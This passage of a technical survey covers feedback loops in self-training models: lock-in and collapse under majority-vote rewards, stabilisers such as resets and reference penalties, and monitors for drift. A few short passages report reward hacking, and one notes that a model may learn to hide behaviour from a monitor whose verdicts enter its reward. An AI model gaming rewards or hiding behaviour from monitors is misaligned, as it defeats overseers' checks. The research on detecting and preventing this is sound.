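Mathematics problems provide broader, though less exact, evidence of lock-in. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems while three models trained on their own majority votes. Across two benchmarks, the models kept solving 44.5% of the problems, became worse at 21.6% and learned to solve 0.7%. The last figure excludes the many problems that a model could already solve but came to solve more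 reliably.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but its accuracy fell on 53.8% of the individual problems. On the problems it ended up getting wrong, the right answer received about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Accuracy rarely recovered on a problem once it had fallen. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the same problems, mostly because its majority answers were right to begin with.

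In Wilson and colleagues' short training run, by contrast, training corrected some wrong majority answers on problems outside the training set, and only 4.4% of the right majority answers turned wrong. Lin and colleagues' models voted on the same problems repeatedly. The two results are consistent if votes on a question tend to entrench its majority answer, while updates from other questions can still change it.

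### How many wrong answers become one

Updates from each question can also affect the others and pull them all towards the same answer. Ding (2026) uses this effect in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* to explain why He and colleagues found collapse only with large sets of problems.

In Ding's model, each question has two possible answers, and half the questions lean toward each. Each question has its own parameter, and all the questions share another, which might represent a general preference for a certain number or format. With N questions, each question's own parameter receives 1/N of the training, but the shared parameter receives a push from every question. These pushes cancel at first, until chance makes them slightly uneven. With votes of three samples, a small shared push grows while the leading answers have a probability below about 79%, and shrinks above that. With more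 questions, each takes longer to pass 79%, so the shared push has more time to grow.

Collapse therefore sets in at a number of questions roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the strength of the shared parameter's influence. Halving the influence allows about four times as many questions. In one simulation the leading answers started at 62%, and the threshold was about 536 questions. Below the threshold, each question settled on its initial leading answer, which was right for 80% of questions. Above it, every question ended with the same answer, and accuracy fell to chance. Close to the threshold, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not, and chance determined which within about the first 100 passes through the data. Ding chose the value of λ, so the threshold's closeness to the 512 problems on which He and colleagues' model collapsed is not confirming evidence.

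Ding ran a better test on a small neural network that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network trained on its own majority votes. Ding built one version so that no parameter could push all the answers the same way, and this version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared parameter with a strong influence, almost every run collapsed. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory does not yet predict collapse reliably. Predictions based on measurements of the untrained network were on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases and underestimated how often collapse occurred.

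### Which outcome is more dangerous?

Collapse does more immediate damage, but it is easy to see. A person can spot a model that always outputs 0 by reading a few answers, and a program can detect it by counting different outputs. A stable wrong answer can be hidden by a rising average, as it was with Llama. It can also persist when a safeguard prevents collapse. Ding added a reward for keeping the network's two answers equally common, and the network stopped giving one answer to everything. Its accuracy still fell to chance because its confident, balanced answers now followed a pattern unrelated to the sums.

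Neither collapse nor a stable wrong answer corrects itself. An operator can end either one by restoring an earlier copy of the system, but has to know that something is wrong and which copy came before the error. The outputs usually show when a collapse began. A stable wrong answer may date from the first round of voting, and every copy since then may contain it. Drift is the easiest of the three to correct if the loop is otherwise linear, because a small, steady outside signal is enough, but without that signal it has no limit.

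The harm from a fault depends on how many cases it affects and how long it lasts. Suppose a classifier sorts 10,000 images a day into ten equally common classes. If it collapses and its operator withdraws it after a day, it has made about 9,000 mistakes. If it instead settles on a wrong answer for 1% of the images, it makes 100 mistakes a day and passes 9,000 after three months. These mistakes also all fall on the same kind of image, as the extra deaths in van Amsterdam and colleagues' hospital fell on one group of patients.

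A stable wrong answer is therefore more dangerous than collapse when people see a system's outputs and keep its earlier versions. But collapse is the greater danger when a system acts before anyone can check it, because a collapsed controller in a power grid or a vehicle could do irreversible harm within seconds, even if the fault was obvious.

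## How much outside information keeps the loop stable?

A small, steady supply of fresh data can correct a loop within a few dozen rounds or hardly at all, depending on what happens to the old data. Hardt compares the two cases for language models that train on a mixture of human text and model-written text. The error here is the gap between the probability a model gives each possible next token and the true probability. If a share w of each round's data is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the error follows the same rule as in the invented loop without sharpening:

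next error = (1 − w) × current error.

With 10% fresh data, the error halves in about seven rounds.

### Fresh data and old data

Correction is much slower if the developer keeps all past data and 10% of each round's additions are fresh, because each batch of fresh text is a smaller share of the growing pool. After t rounds, the error is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 (2^10) times as many rounds. The table applies Hardt's equations to a starting pool that is the same size as each round's additions.

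| Fresh share of new data | Old data | Error left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Discarded | 35% | Less than 0.01% |
| 10% | Kept | 81% | 66% |
| 50% | Discarded | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 50% | Kept | 34% | 11% |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping old data limits the build-up of random errors. But it also preserves any mistakes in the first dataset, and later models repeat them. Keeping all the data is safest when the first dataset was accurate.

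The share of fresh data in each round can shrink over time and still remove the error, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the rest of each round's data comes from the latest model, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its initial size, which approaches zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to only about 0.64, and the error never falls below half its initial size.

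These results assume unlimited samples, so that each model matches its training data exactly. With limited samples, every round adds new random errors, and the total error levels off above zero. The equations also leave out sharpening. In the invented loop, sharpening raised the outside share needed to guarantee recovery to about 17%.

A model also needs more fresh data when the world is changing. If the true probabilities move by the same small amount each round, Hardt's first equation implies that a model with 10% fresh data ends up ten rounds behind, and a model with 50% ends up two rounds behind. Stored examples can replace fresh data in the equation, but the model then converges to the world as it was when the examples were collected.

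### When and what to reset

A reset restores what the model had learned before it began to adapt and adds no new information, so it helps only if that earlier state was sound. RDumb prevents collapse by fully resetting the model every 1,000 updates, but each reset discards useful learning along with the errors.

Lim and colleagues measured this loss on the hardest of the long ImageNet streams. About 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy, by 11.55 percentage points on average, and the model then took an average of 214 batches to recover. The other resets raised accuracy by 4.32 points. On average, then, a reset immediately lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Over the whole stream, however, accuracy was 9.8% with resets and 0.3% without them, because the resets kept interrupting the collapse.

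Their own method, ASR, resets the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated. For each batch, it averages the model's scores for each class, converts the averages into probabilities p_c, and calculates

C = Σ p_c log p_c.

This is entropy with the sign reversed, so C rises towards zero as the predictions concentrate on one class. Whenever C exceeds its running average, the method resets some of the network's layers to their original weights. The further C is above that average, the more layers it resets, starting with those nearest the output, where the damage from wrong labels begins. For example, resetting half of a 15-layer network restores the last eight layers. A penalty then pulls the parameters that mattered most for earlier images towards a running average of their adapted values, which recovers some of what the reset erased.

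The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each level of difficulty. Lim and colleagues reran every method in their own code, and ETA scored much higher on the medium streams than the 1.1% Press and colleagues had reported.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA with full resets every 1,000 updates | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
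| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| CoTTA (slow-moving teacher) | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| CMF (mixes in stored weights that slowly change) | 49.3 | 40.6 | 0.9 |
| ROID (mixes in the original weights) | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with full resets every 1,000 updates | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

ROID continually mixes some of the original weights back into the model. CMF extends this by letting the stored weights change along with the updated model. The two did about equally well on the easy and medium streams, but on the hard ones CMF did worse than no adaptation, so the changing weights gave less protection than the fixed ones.

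Both the timing and the extent of ASR's resets affected accuracy. On one version of the hard stream, ROID with ASR scored 21.4%, compared with 17.2% when the resets followed a fixed schedule and 16.0% when each reset restored the whole model. Partial resets also let the model build on what it had learned. When four kinds of image damage recurred 20 times, ROID with ASR improved from 35.7% on the first pass to 43.0% on the last. With full resets, accuracy barely changed, going from 35.6% to 35.8%.

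ASR can't distinguish a collapsing model from a camera feed that really does contain only a few kinds of object. This confusion did little harm in the tests, and lowering the threshold even improved accuracy, though it caused more unnecessary resets. More seriously, a stable wrong answer may not make the predictions more concentrated, in which case ASR wouldn't reset the model. ASR also raised the time per batch with ROID from 0.125 to 0.200 seconds.

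### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a gentler anchor, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. It needs no training, but it has to process every answer the current model writes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that this can take a lot of compute at scale.

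A weak penalty may give very little protection. When He and colleagues added one to majority-vote training, it delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps and made training less steady. A strong penalty keeps the model closer to the reference but also limits what the model can learn.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that there may be no good middle setting for the penalty when training with REINFORCE, a basic learning method. In the case they construct, the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Getting close to the highest possible reward requires a weak penalty, but under a weak penalty, training first makes the best answer exponentially rarer, even as the average reward rises. Once the model almost never gives that answer, training has almost nothing to reinforce, and recovery takes exponentially many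 steps.

One remedy, which Huang and colleagues call a "reference reset", is to keep the penalty strong and periodically replace the reference with the latest model. The reset itself does not change the model's weights. Each stage between resets allows only a small change, but the changes add up.

Experiments support moving the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adopted this method because the penalty could increasingly dominate training, making the model's updates smaller and smaller. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that gradually weakening the penalty while keeping the old reference helped, but moving the reference worked better.

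A reference that moves with the model no longer limits how far the model can drift in total. Huang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the reward is correct. The sharpening formula from He and colleagues also uses a moving reference, but its reward comes from a majority vote, so a wrong answer can still take over. A moving reference is therefore a good choice only if the reward comes from a reliable outside source.

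### Labels from people

A few correct answers can help identify which of a model's own answers are reliable. *TraPO* (2025) trains on a small set of questions with known answers and uses them to select reliable rewards for a larger set without answers. With 10% of the labels, it performed almost as well as training with all of them. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal features for correct and incorrect answers to the labelled questions, then uses the difference to judge the model's answers to the unlabelled ones. With 10% of the labels, it outperformed fully supervised training.

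This is consistent with the 17% threshold in the invented loop. The verified answers in that loop didn't affect how the model treated the rest of its data, whereas the labelled 10% here also changes which of the other rewards count, so it influences much more than a tenth of the training signal.

It also matters which questions people label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared ways of choosing questions for labelling in maths and logic tasks. In one comparison, every method chose only from questions that the model itself had labelled wrongly. Choosing by a measure of how much harm each wrong label would do still reduced collapse substantially. That measure requires the correct answers, however, so the result is more useful as evidence that the choice matters than as a guide to making it.

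Labelling can take less effort if people only say whether the model's answer is right. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (2025) uses this feedback on a few images to guide adaptation on many unlabelled ones. A "yes" identifies the correct class, but a "no" on ImageNet rules out only one of 1,000 classes.

Even accurate labels can leave an error uncorrected if people collect them selectively. Suppose the person who receives Ms Okafor's mail corrects every mistake in the inbox but never opens the spam folder. The corrections are all accurate, but none concerns her messages. Hardt's equation applies separately to each context, so a 10% fresh share overall doesn't help with a kind of case where the fresh share is zero. A label can also measure the wrong thing, as Face ID's passcode did when Marta typed it.

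### Checks by a program

He and colleagues argue that outside checkers are more promising than a model's agreement with itself, because a compiler or a proof checker does not become less reliable as the model changes. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one. A program can quickly test a proposed formula for an integral by calculating its values at a few points, even if the formula was difficult to find. The proof language Lean can check in seconds a proof that may have taken a mathematician years to find.

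The Countdown experiment tested a weaker version of this idea, since the model graded its own solutions. This worked much better than rewarding the model's confidence, and after an early dip the grades stayed more than 50% accurate. The result is encouraging for tasks whose answers are easy to check, but arithmetic is an unusually favourable case.

An imperfect checker can produce early gains that later reverse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies loops in which a checker filters a model's output and the model trains on what remains. In their linear model, the loop converges to the checker's own estimate of the truth, as long as the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but does not change where the loop ends.

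In an invented example, the truth is 10, the model's first estimate is 14, and the checker's estimate is 9. If each round halves the model's distance from 9, its estimates are 14, 11.5, 10.25, 9.63, 9.31 and so on. The error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds, then grows towards 1, so the loop would seem to work almost perfectly to anyone who stopped watching after the second round.

Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, then repeatedly retrained it on the 10% of its output for each digit that a checker rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, its distance from real images was 21.2 (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images. But the strongest checker had trained on those same 60,000 images, so the improvement still depended on real data. Weaker checkers stopped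 helping sooner or made the generator worse, and without a checker the generator's images deteriorated badly.

A checker may also test only part of the task. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model, M-Thinker, that was given a maths question in Thai. It answered correctly, but its reasoning switched repeatedly between English and Chinese, so a Thai reader could not have followed it. A language detector still rated the response as almost 100% Thai. A reward based on the answer and the detector would not have penalised the response.

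### Learning how the world reacts

When predictions change the world, an operator can gain information by choosing which models to deploy. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, look for a mixture of models whose average error is within ε of the lowest that any single model could achieve on the same data. Their method searches for it in four steps:

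1. Start with the full range of allowed parameter values and deploy a model from inside it.
2. Use the resulting data to estimate which changes to the parameters would reduce the error.
3. Discard the part of the range that lies in the opposite direction, then deploy a model from what remains.
4. After enough rounds, calculate how often to use each of the models already tried.

For a model with d parameters, the number of deployments is roughly proportional to

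d × log(1/ε).

The number of deployments needed by Farina and Perdomo's earlier approach grew as a power of 1/ε. If that power were 2, making ε a hundred times smaller would require 10,000 times as many deployments. With the new method, the same reduction adds only about 5 deployments per parameter, before constant factors. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, at high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case.

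The method works however strongly the predictions affect the world, but it is practical only for small models. For a model with only 20 parameters and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 90 deployments, while Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large platform might manage only a few dozen a year. A language model has billions of parameters. The proof also requires the error to be convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck, and this is generally not true of large neural networks.

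If predictions affect the data only weakly, the operator can average the parameters of the models in the mixture and deploy one stable model instead. In either case, the stable result can still be harmful, as it was at the hospital that withheld treatment.

### What each stabiliser depends on

| Stabiliser | Source of information | Main cost | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | People or events that the model did not influence | Continual collection | Lags behind a changing world |
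| Stored examples | The world at an earlier date | Storage, and permission to keep the data | Pulls the model towards outdated facts |
| Reset | An earlier copy of the model | Lower accuracy while the model relearns | Erases useful learning |
| Reference penalty | A frozen earlier model | Running a second model on every answer | Too weak to protect, or too strong to allow learning |
| Slow teacher | An average of recent models | Keeping a second copy of the model | Absorbs the same errors more slowly |
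| Human labels | People's judgment | People's time | Misses the cases that nobody looks at |
| Program that checks answers | Fixed rules, or data the checker trained on | Building and running the checker | Rewards whatever passes an incomplete test |
| Planned deployments | The world's reaction to several models | Many releases, some of them poor | Settles on a stable but harmful model |

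## Can harmful drift be seen early?

A reset or rollback is most useful if the operator notices the fault before it has done much harm. A few monitors warn before performance falls, but most detect the fall some time after it has begun. How much a monitor can detect depends on whether it has only the system's inputs and outputs, or also some correct answers or access to the system's internal state.

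### Signals that need no labels

The spread of predicted classes is a good indicator of collapse. Lim and colleagues found that the concentration score behind ASR's resets had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the hardest ImageNet stream. The score averages the model's outputs before converting them into probabilities. When the researchers reversed that order, confident predictions counted for less, the resets no longer prevented collapse, and accuracy was 0.69%.

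*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a check that periodically has the model reclassify a stored bank of examples covering all the classes, then measures the largest share put into one class. This check should be less prone to false alarms when the inputs themselves become less varied, such as when a camera sees a street full of cars, because the bank stays the same.

Entropy is harder to interpret because it falls both when a model learns a task well and when it collapses. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to do research over 75 or more steps, counts a sustained fall in entropy as collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. The training program then restores the last copy of the model saved before the collapse and continues with a lower learning rate and a stronger incentive to vary the output. This rule works only if the reward is trustworthy. When the reward is based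 on majority voting, it keeps rising as accuracy falls, so the rule would not detect the problem.

An agent's behaviour can change before its reward falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the number of turns an agent took per attempt jumped about 15 training steps before its reward collapsed. It suggests saving a copy of the model and intervening when the count passes 1.5 times its normal level. This threshold is only a rule of thumb, and a batch of harder tasks could also raise the count.

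*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) has the best measurements of how early a warning can come. Wang trained agents on simulated household tasks and gave them a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt at a task failed, the attempts differed only in this extra reward, and the training method scaled those tiny differences up to full strength. The agents ended up predicting their surroundings perfectly and completing almost no tasks. In a separate test, a warning rule based on this analysis detected all three collapses between 13 and 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. The results are promising but include only three collapses, and a rule that detects half of all collapses would detect all three one time in eight.

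### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate the accuracy itself. In Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, the estimate comes from running the adapted classifier ten times on each image with random parts of the network switched off. If the answers often differ from the classifier's normal answer, its accuracy is probably low. A collapsed model, however, gives the same answer every time, so the method also uses the entropy of the average prediction, E:

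estimated error = (E / maximum E)^(−3) × disagreement.

If the predictions are spread evenly over the classes, the first factor is 1. If E has fallen to half its maximum, the factor is 8, so a disagreement of 10% becomes an estimated error of 80%.

The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for this method and four simpler ones. The test used CIFAR-100-C, a set of damaged photographs in 100 classes, and the kind of damage kept changing. Adaptation failed with Tent and EATA but succeeded with CoTTA.

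| Basis of the estimate | Tent | EATA | CoTTA | Average for six adaptation methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 58 | 77 | 36 | 41 |
| Agreement with the model before its latest update | 81 | 94 | 35 | 54 |
| Agreement with the frozen original | 10 | 2 | 20 | 17 |
| Accuracy on labelled, undamaged photographs | 11 | 2 | 46 | 22 |
| AETTA | 6 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

Comparing successive versions was the worst method, because one update changes few answers and the two versions agree even when both are wrong. Agreement with the frozen original, measured in this test on slightly altered images, detected failure well but underrated successful adaptation, since a model that has learned something useful should give some different answers from the original. Lim and colleagues use the same kind of disagreement to judge how far the images have shifted, so high disagreement may reflect a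 difficult stream of images rather than a damaged model.

AETTA's accuracy estimates were off by an average of between 5 and 10 percentage points over all the datasets tested. That is close enough to detect a collapse, but not a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. AETTA also assumes that a healthy model's predictions are spread widely across classes, so its estimates could be wrong on a stream with few classes.

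Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to reset a model. Their program reset it if the last five estimates were lower than the five before, or if an estimate fell below a fixed limit such as 20%. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points on average, compared with 8.7 points for resets timed to the exact moment the damage changed. But for three methods that had been adapting well, false alarms triggered resets that lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

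### Tests that run all the time

A monitor that checks every batch has many chances to give a false alarm. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole run to 20%. It uses a confidence sequence, here a lower bound on the average error that holds at all steps at once with a chosen probability. The alarm sounds when this bound exceeds the model's original error by more than a set tolerance, usually 5 percentage points.

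Without labels, the test counts predictions whose uncertainty is above a threshold. In simplified form, the bound is

error in use ≥ share flagged as uncertain in use − share flagged but correct on the original data.

If the monitor flags 40% of predictions now, and 10% of the original predictions were flagged but correct, at least 30% of the current predictions are wrong. Methods such as Tent make a model less uncertain whether or not it is right, so the monitor resets its threshold after each update, using 1,000 labelled examples from the original data.

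The alarm sounded within 25 steps on heavily damaged ImageNet photographs. It stayed silent on undamaged ones and on satellite images where the error remained within the tolerance. It also sounded shortly after the researchers made Tent collapse by raising its learning rate. With methods that adapt only the last layer of the network, the alarm failed under severe damage until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a different measure. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) introduced an earlier test of this kind, but its bound on the classification error was very loose in the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues.

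The guarantee against false alarms depends on how often the flag marks correct predictions as uncertain. If this happens more often than it did on the original data, the increase must be no larger than the rate at which the flag misses real errors. The condition held in nearly all the tests, but an operator can check it only with labels.

The test can also be slow, because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. If a model's error is 10% for 900 batches and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 300 batches to reach 15%, even before any allowance for chance.

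### Signals that need a few labels

An operator with some labelled cases can test every version of the system on them, but the results can be misleading. In the fourth row of the table above, accuracy on undamaged photographs revealed the failures of Tent and EATA but was 46 points off for CoTTA, because the photographs the model had to classify in use were damaged. A fixed set of test cases shows whether a system has forgotten something it used to do well. To measure how well it is doing now, the operator needs labels for a random sample of current cases. The system must not learn from any of these test cases, or it may improve on them without improving on others.

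Labels can also reveal a gap between reward and accuracy. If the model earns more reward while solving fewer problems with known solutions, it is learning to increase its reward instead of doing the task. Some damage has already happened by the time this gap appears. The gap can be a false alarm if the problems with known solutions are harder than the rest.

He et al. use such a comparison to choose between models before a long training run. They train each candidate with majority-vote rewards and track the reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those based on the true solutions. The Model Collapse Step is the first training step at which this share falls below 1%. At that point, the model's repeated answers to almost every question agree with one another but are almost always wrong, like those of the model that answered 0 to everything.

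Seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, under settings chosen to speed up the collapse. Models that collapsed later gained more on the AIME 2024 competition from ordinary reinforcement learning with true solutions. The number of steps before collapse predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares how often a model succeeds in one attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in 256. The trial runs used to measure collapse took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training.

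This is useful for choosing a model, but it can't give early warning, because a model has to collapse before it has a score. There are also only seven models, in two groups, one collapsing by step 22 and the other after step 100, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the groups. He and colleagues say that the method needs no true solutions, but their formula for reward accuracy uses them, so the measure as defined needs labels.

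Other forecasts can be made before training starts. Hwang and colleagues' law predicts which of two close answers will win a majority vote. *SimHack* (2026) simulates a planned training run to predict when at least half of a model's attempts will exploit a flaw in the reward. That point varies widely with the training settings and somewhat between identical runs. *SimHack* warns against adding a monitor's verdicts to the reward, since the model may then learn to hide its behaviour from the monitor.

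### Inside the model and its memory

Some signs of harmful drift come from the model's internal activity. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a finding by Miao and others that the total size of the signals in a language model's last layer drops sharply when the model exploits its reward. The survey takes this as a sign that the model is ignoring the user's request and producing a template that earns a high reward. The measurement takes little extra computation because the model already computes these signals. But the drop happens during the exploitation, so it may not give any advance warning.

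The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes tracking the internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests. If researchers had identified 50 such features, a program could check them after every batch of updates, which would be quicker than testing thousands of prompts. The features might also weaken before the model's behaviour changed. The tools for this do not exist yet, and an update might cause a false alarm by moving the same behaviour to other features.

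If an agent keeps notes, its operator can rerun a few tasks with and without each new note. Using the same tasks avoids blaming a note for failures caused by harder tasks. Reading the notes may also give an earlier warning than testing behaviour. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied was safe until round 60, when its safety fell suddenly, but a misleading rating had entered its memory before then.

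### Warning signs from ecology

Ecologists look for signs that a lake or a forest is losing its ability to recover from disturbances. The same idea applies to a feedback loop. If a random disturbance of fixed size hits the loop in every round, then

next deviation = feedback factor × current deviation + disturbance.

As the factor f approaches 1, deviations take longer to fade, so successive measurements become more alike. Their correlation, called autocorrelation, equals f. The variance of the measurements is 1/(1 − f²) times the variance of the disturbances, which is 1.3 times at f = 0.5 and 10.3 times at f = 0.95.

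*Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) explains how these measures mislead. A single drought can raise the variance of an ecosystem that is in no danger, and if there is too little data, the variance can fall just before a collapse. The paper therefore recommends checking that both measures rise together.

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that these warnings fail for models that train on their own sharpened output, because the collapse is a sudden jump. But by their first theorem, the feedback factor reaches exactly 1 at the threshold for collapse. If the sharpening grows stronger gradually, deviations should therefore fade more and more slowly beforehand. A sudden jump does not rule out a warning, though a large random disturbance could still tip the system before the signs were clear. They tested their theory on a very small language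 model with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) also describes model collapse as a tipping point, and proposes a training method to prevent it. The case for using ecology's warning signs on learning systems still rests mostly on theory.

These signs would not reveal a system that has already settled on a wrong answer. In the invented loop with 10% verified answers, the feedback factor at the stable wrong answer was about 0.3, so disturbances faded quickly and the system looked very stable.

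### Why a stable wrong answer can look healthy

Ms Okafor might be an accountant or a fraudster. In both cases she sends exactly the same messages, and the filter marks them all as spam. A monitor that receives only the messages and the filter's decisions gets identical data either way, so it must be equally likely to raise an alarm. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm when she is a fraudster, it has only a 5% chance of detecting the mistake when she is an accountant. Inspecting the filter's word list would not help, because that is identical too.

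Label-free monitors avoid this problem by assuming that the system's outputs are related to the truth in some way, for example that uncertain predictions are more often wrong. That assumption can fail when the system consistently gives the same wrong answer. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems where its majority answer was wrong, and its answers converged smoothly until nearly all of them earned the reward. The reward curve would have been the same if the model had converged on correct answers.

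Tracking the votes on each question over time reveals more, but it still doesn't show which answer is right. Lin and colleagues point out that existing remedies for wrong votes treat them as a static fault and do not examine how they develop during training. A log of the votes could show the answer 12 overtaking 15 on a maths problem, but it would look the same whether the model was correcting a mistake or making one.

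Some wrong answers leave evidence inside the system. The model that answered 0 to the sugar question had first calculated 68.4 grams, and a program could have detected the mismatch. If the reasoning contains the same mistake as the answer, only outside information can reveal it.

### How many labelled cases are enough?

Suppose a system is normally right 90% of the time, and its operator wants to detect a fall to 85%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of independent, randomly chosen cases needed is approximately

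n = (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² / 0.05² ≈ 252.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the standard bell curve and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. In about 250 cases, a healthy system makes 25 mistakes on average, and one that has fallen to 85% accuracy makes about 38. The operator raises the alarm at 34 mistakes. Detecting a fall to 88% instead would take about 1,470 cases.

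The cases must be independent of one another and of the system. Photographs taken a second apart provide much less information than the same number taken on different days. If the people who label the cases can see the system's answers, they may repeat its mistakes.

Detecting rare harms takes far more cases. If a system does something harmful once in 1,000 cases, a sample of 250 has a 78% chance of containing no examples. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 3,000 cases, and detecting a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 takes about 9,000. A mistake confined to 1% of inputs is also easy to miss, because a random sample of 250 contains only about two or three of those inputs. An operator who suspects a problem in a particular group of cases should sample that group separately.

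Repeated testing also raises the number of cases needed. If the operator of a healthy system runs a new test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Reducing that to 5% requires a false-alarm chance of only about 0.1% per test, which raises the weekly sample from about 250 cases to about 600. A confidence sequence based on labelled cases can reduce the number needed because it combines evidence from successive weeks instead of starting again each week.

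## Do the classifier results hold for language models that keep learning?

Researchers developed many of these stabilisers and monitors for image classifiers. Whether they also work for a language model depends on how closely its feedback loop resembles a classifier's, which depends first on what the model trains on.

### What is the model learning from?

A language model can train on outside text, such as a user's prompt, a manual or an error message, by learning to predict each next token. The text itself supplies the correct token. A model can also train on text it wrote, or train to become more confident in its own answers, as when a majority vote among those answers decides the reward. In both of these cases, the training target comes from the model's own output.

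Training on outside text can still make answers worse. Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, updated a model on each prompt before it answered, then discarded the update. A small update changes the log-probability of the correct answer by approximately

learning rate × (g_prompt · g_answer).

Here g_prompt is the direction to move the weights to predict the prompt better, and g_answer is the direction that makes the correct answer more probable. The product is positive if the two point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. If a user pastes in a page of angry complaints and asks for a polite reply, learning to predict the complaints could make the polite reply less likely. Xu and colleagues trained a small network to choose the size of the update for each layer and step, but that training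 required prompts with known answers.

### A small language model that collapsed

The closest parallel to the classifier experiments is *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which applied Tent, CoTTA and several related methods to XLM-RoBERTa-Base. This language model has about 270 million parameters and answers a question by marking a phrase in a passage. It was trained on clean English examples, then given a sequence of 7 or 11 new tasks without labels, including questions with typing or speech-recognition errors, questions in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, and trivia.

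The researchers ran each sequence in three orders. The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct answer. The last column shows results for a version of the model that had extra training to cope with such changes.

| Method | 7 tasks | 11 tasks | 11 tasks, more robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 52.5 | 55.9 | 59.9 |
| Tent | 32.3 | 21.3 | 39.3 |
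| CoTTA | 49.1 | 29.1 | 55.6 |
| SoTTA (balances the classes it trains on) | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.2 |
| SAR (skips unreliable predictions) | 52.2 | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| CTTA-T | 54.0 | 57.7 | 60.9 |

In the worst order, Tent's score fell to 8.3%. Liu and colleagues report that its outputs became biased towards particular classes, which is how image classifiers collapsed too.

The paper's own method, CTTA-T, uses a teacher and a student. It runs the teacher several times with random parts switched off, then adjusts or discards uncertain predictions depending on how well the runs agree. The teacher changes faster when the incoming text changes. After each update, the method also resets a random selection of the teacher's parameters to their original values. Without these partial resets, the average score over all six sequences was 47.6%, which is 6.6 points worse than no adaptation. With them, it was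 55.9%, only 1.6 points better than no adaptation.

### Larger models in shorter tests

Tent did much less damage to a model about 30 times as large. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer maths questions while Tent lowered the entropy of the first eight tokens of its answers. They also tested their own method, ZeroSiam, which makes two slightly different predictions from the same internal signals, lowers the entropy of one, and penalises disagreement between the two. The table converts their percentages into numbers of correct answers.

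| Question set | Questions | No adaptation | Tent | ZeroSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 246 | 250 | 263 |
| CollegeMath | 1,200 | 300 | 290 | 315 |
| Minerva | 272 | 57 | 56 | 60 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 2,002 | 604 | 598 | 642 |

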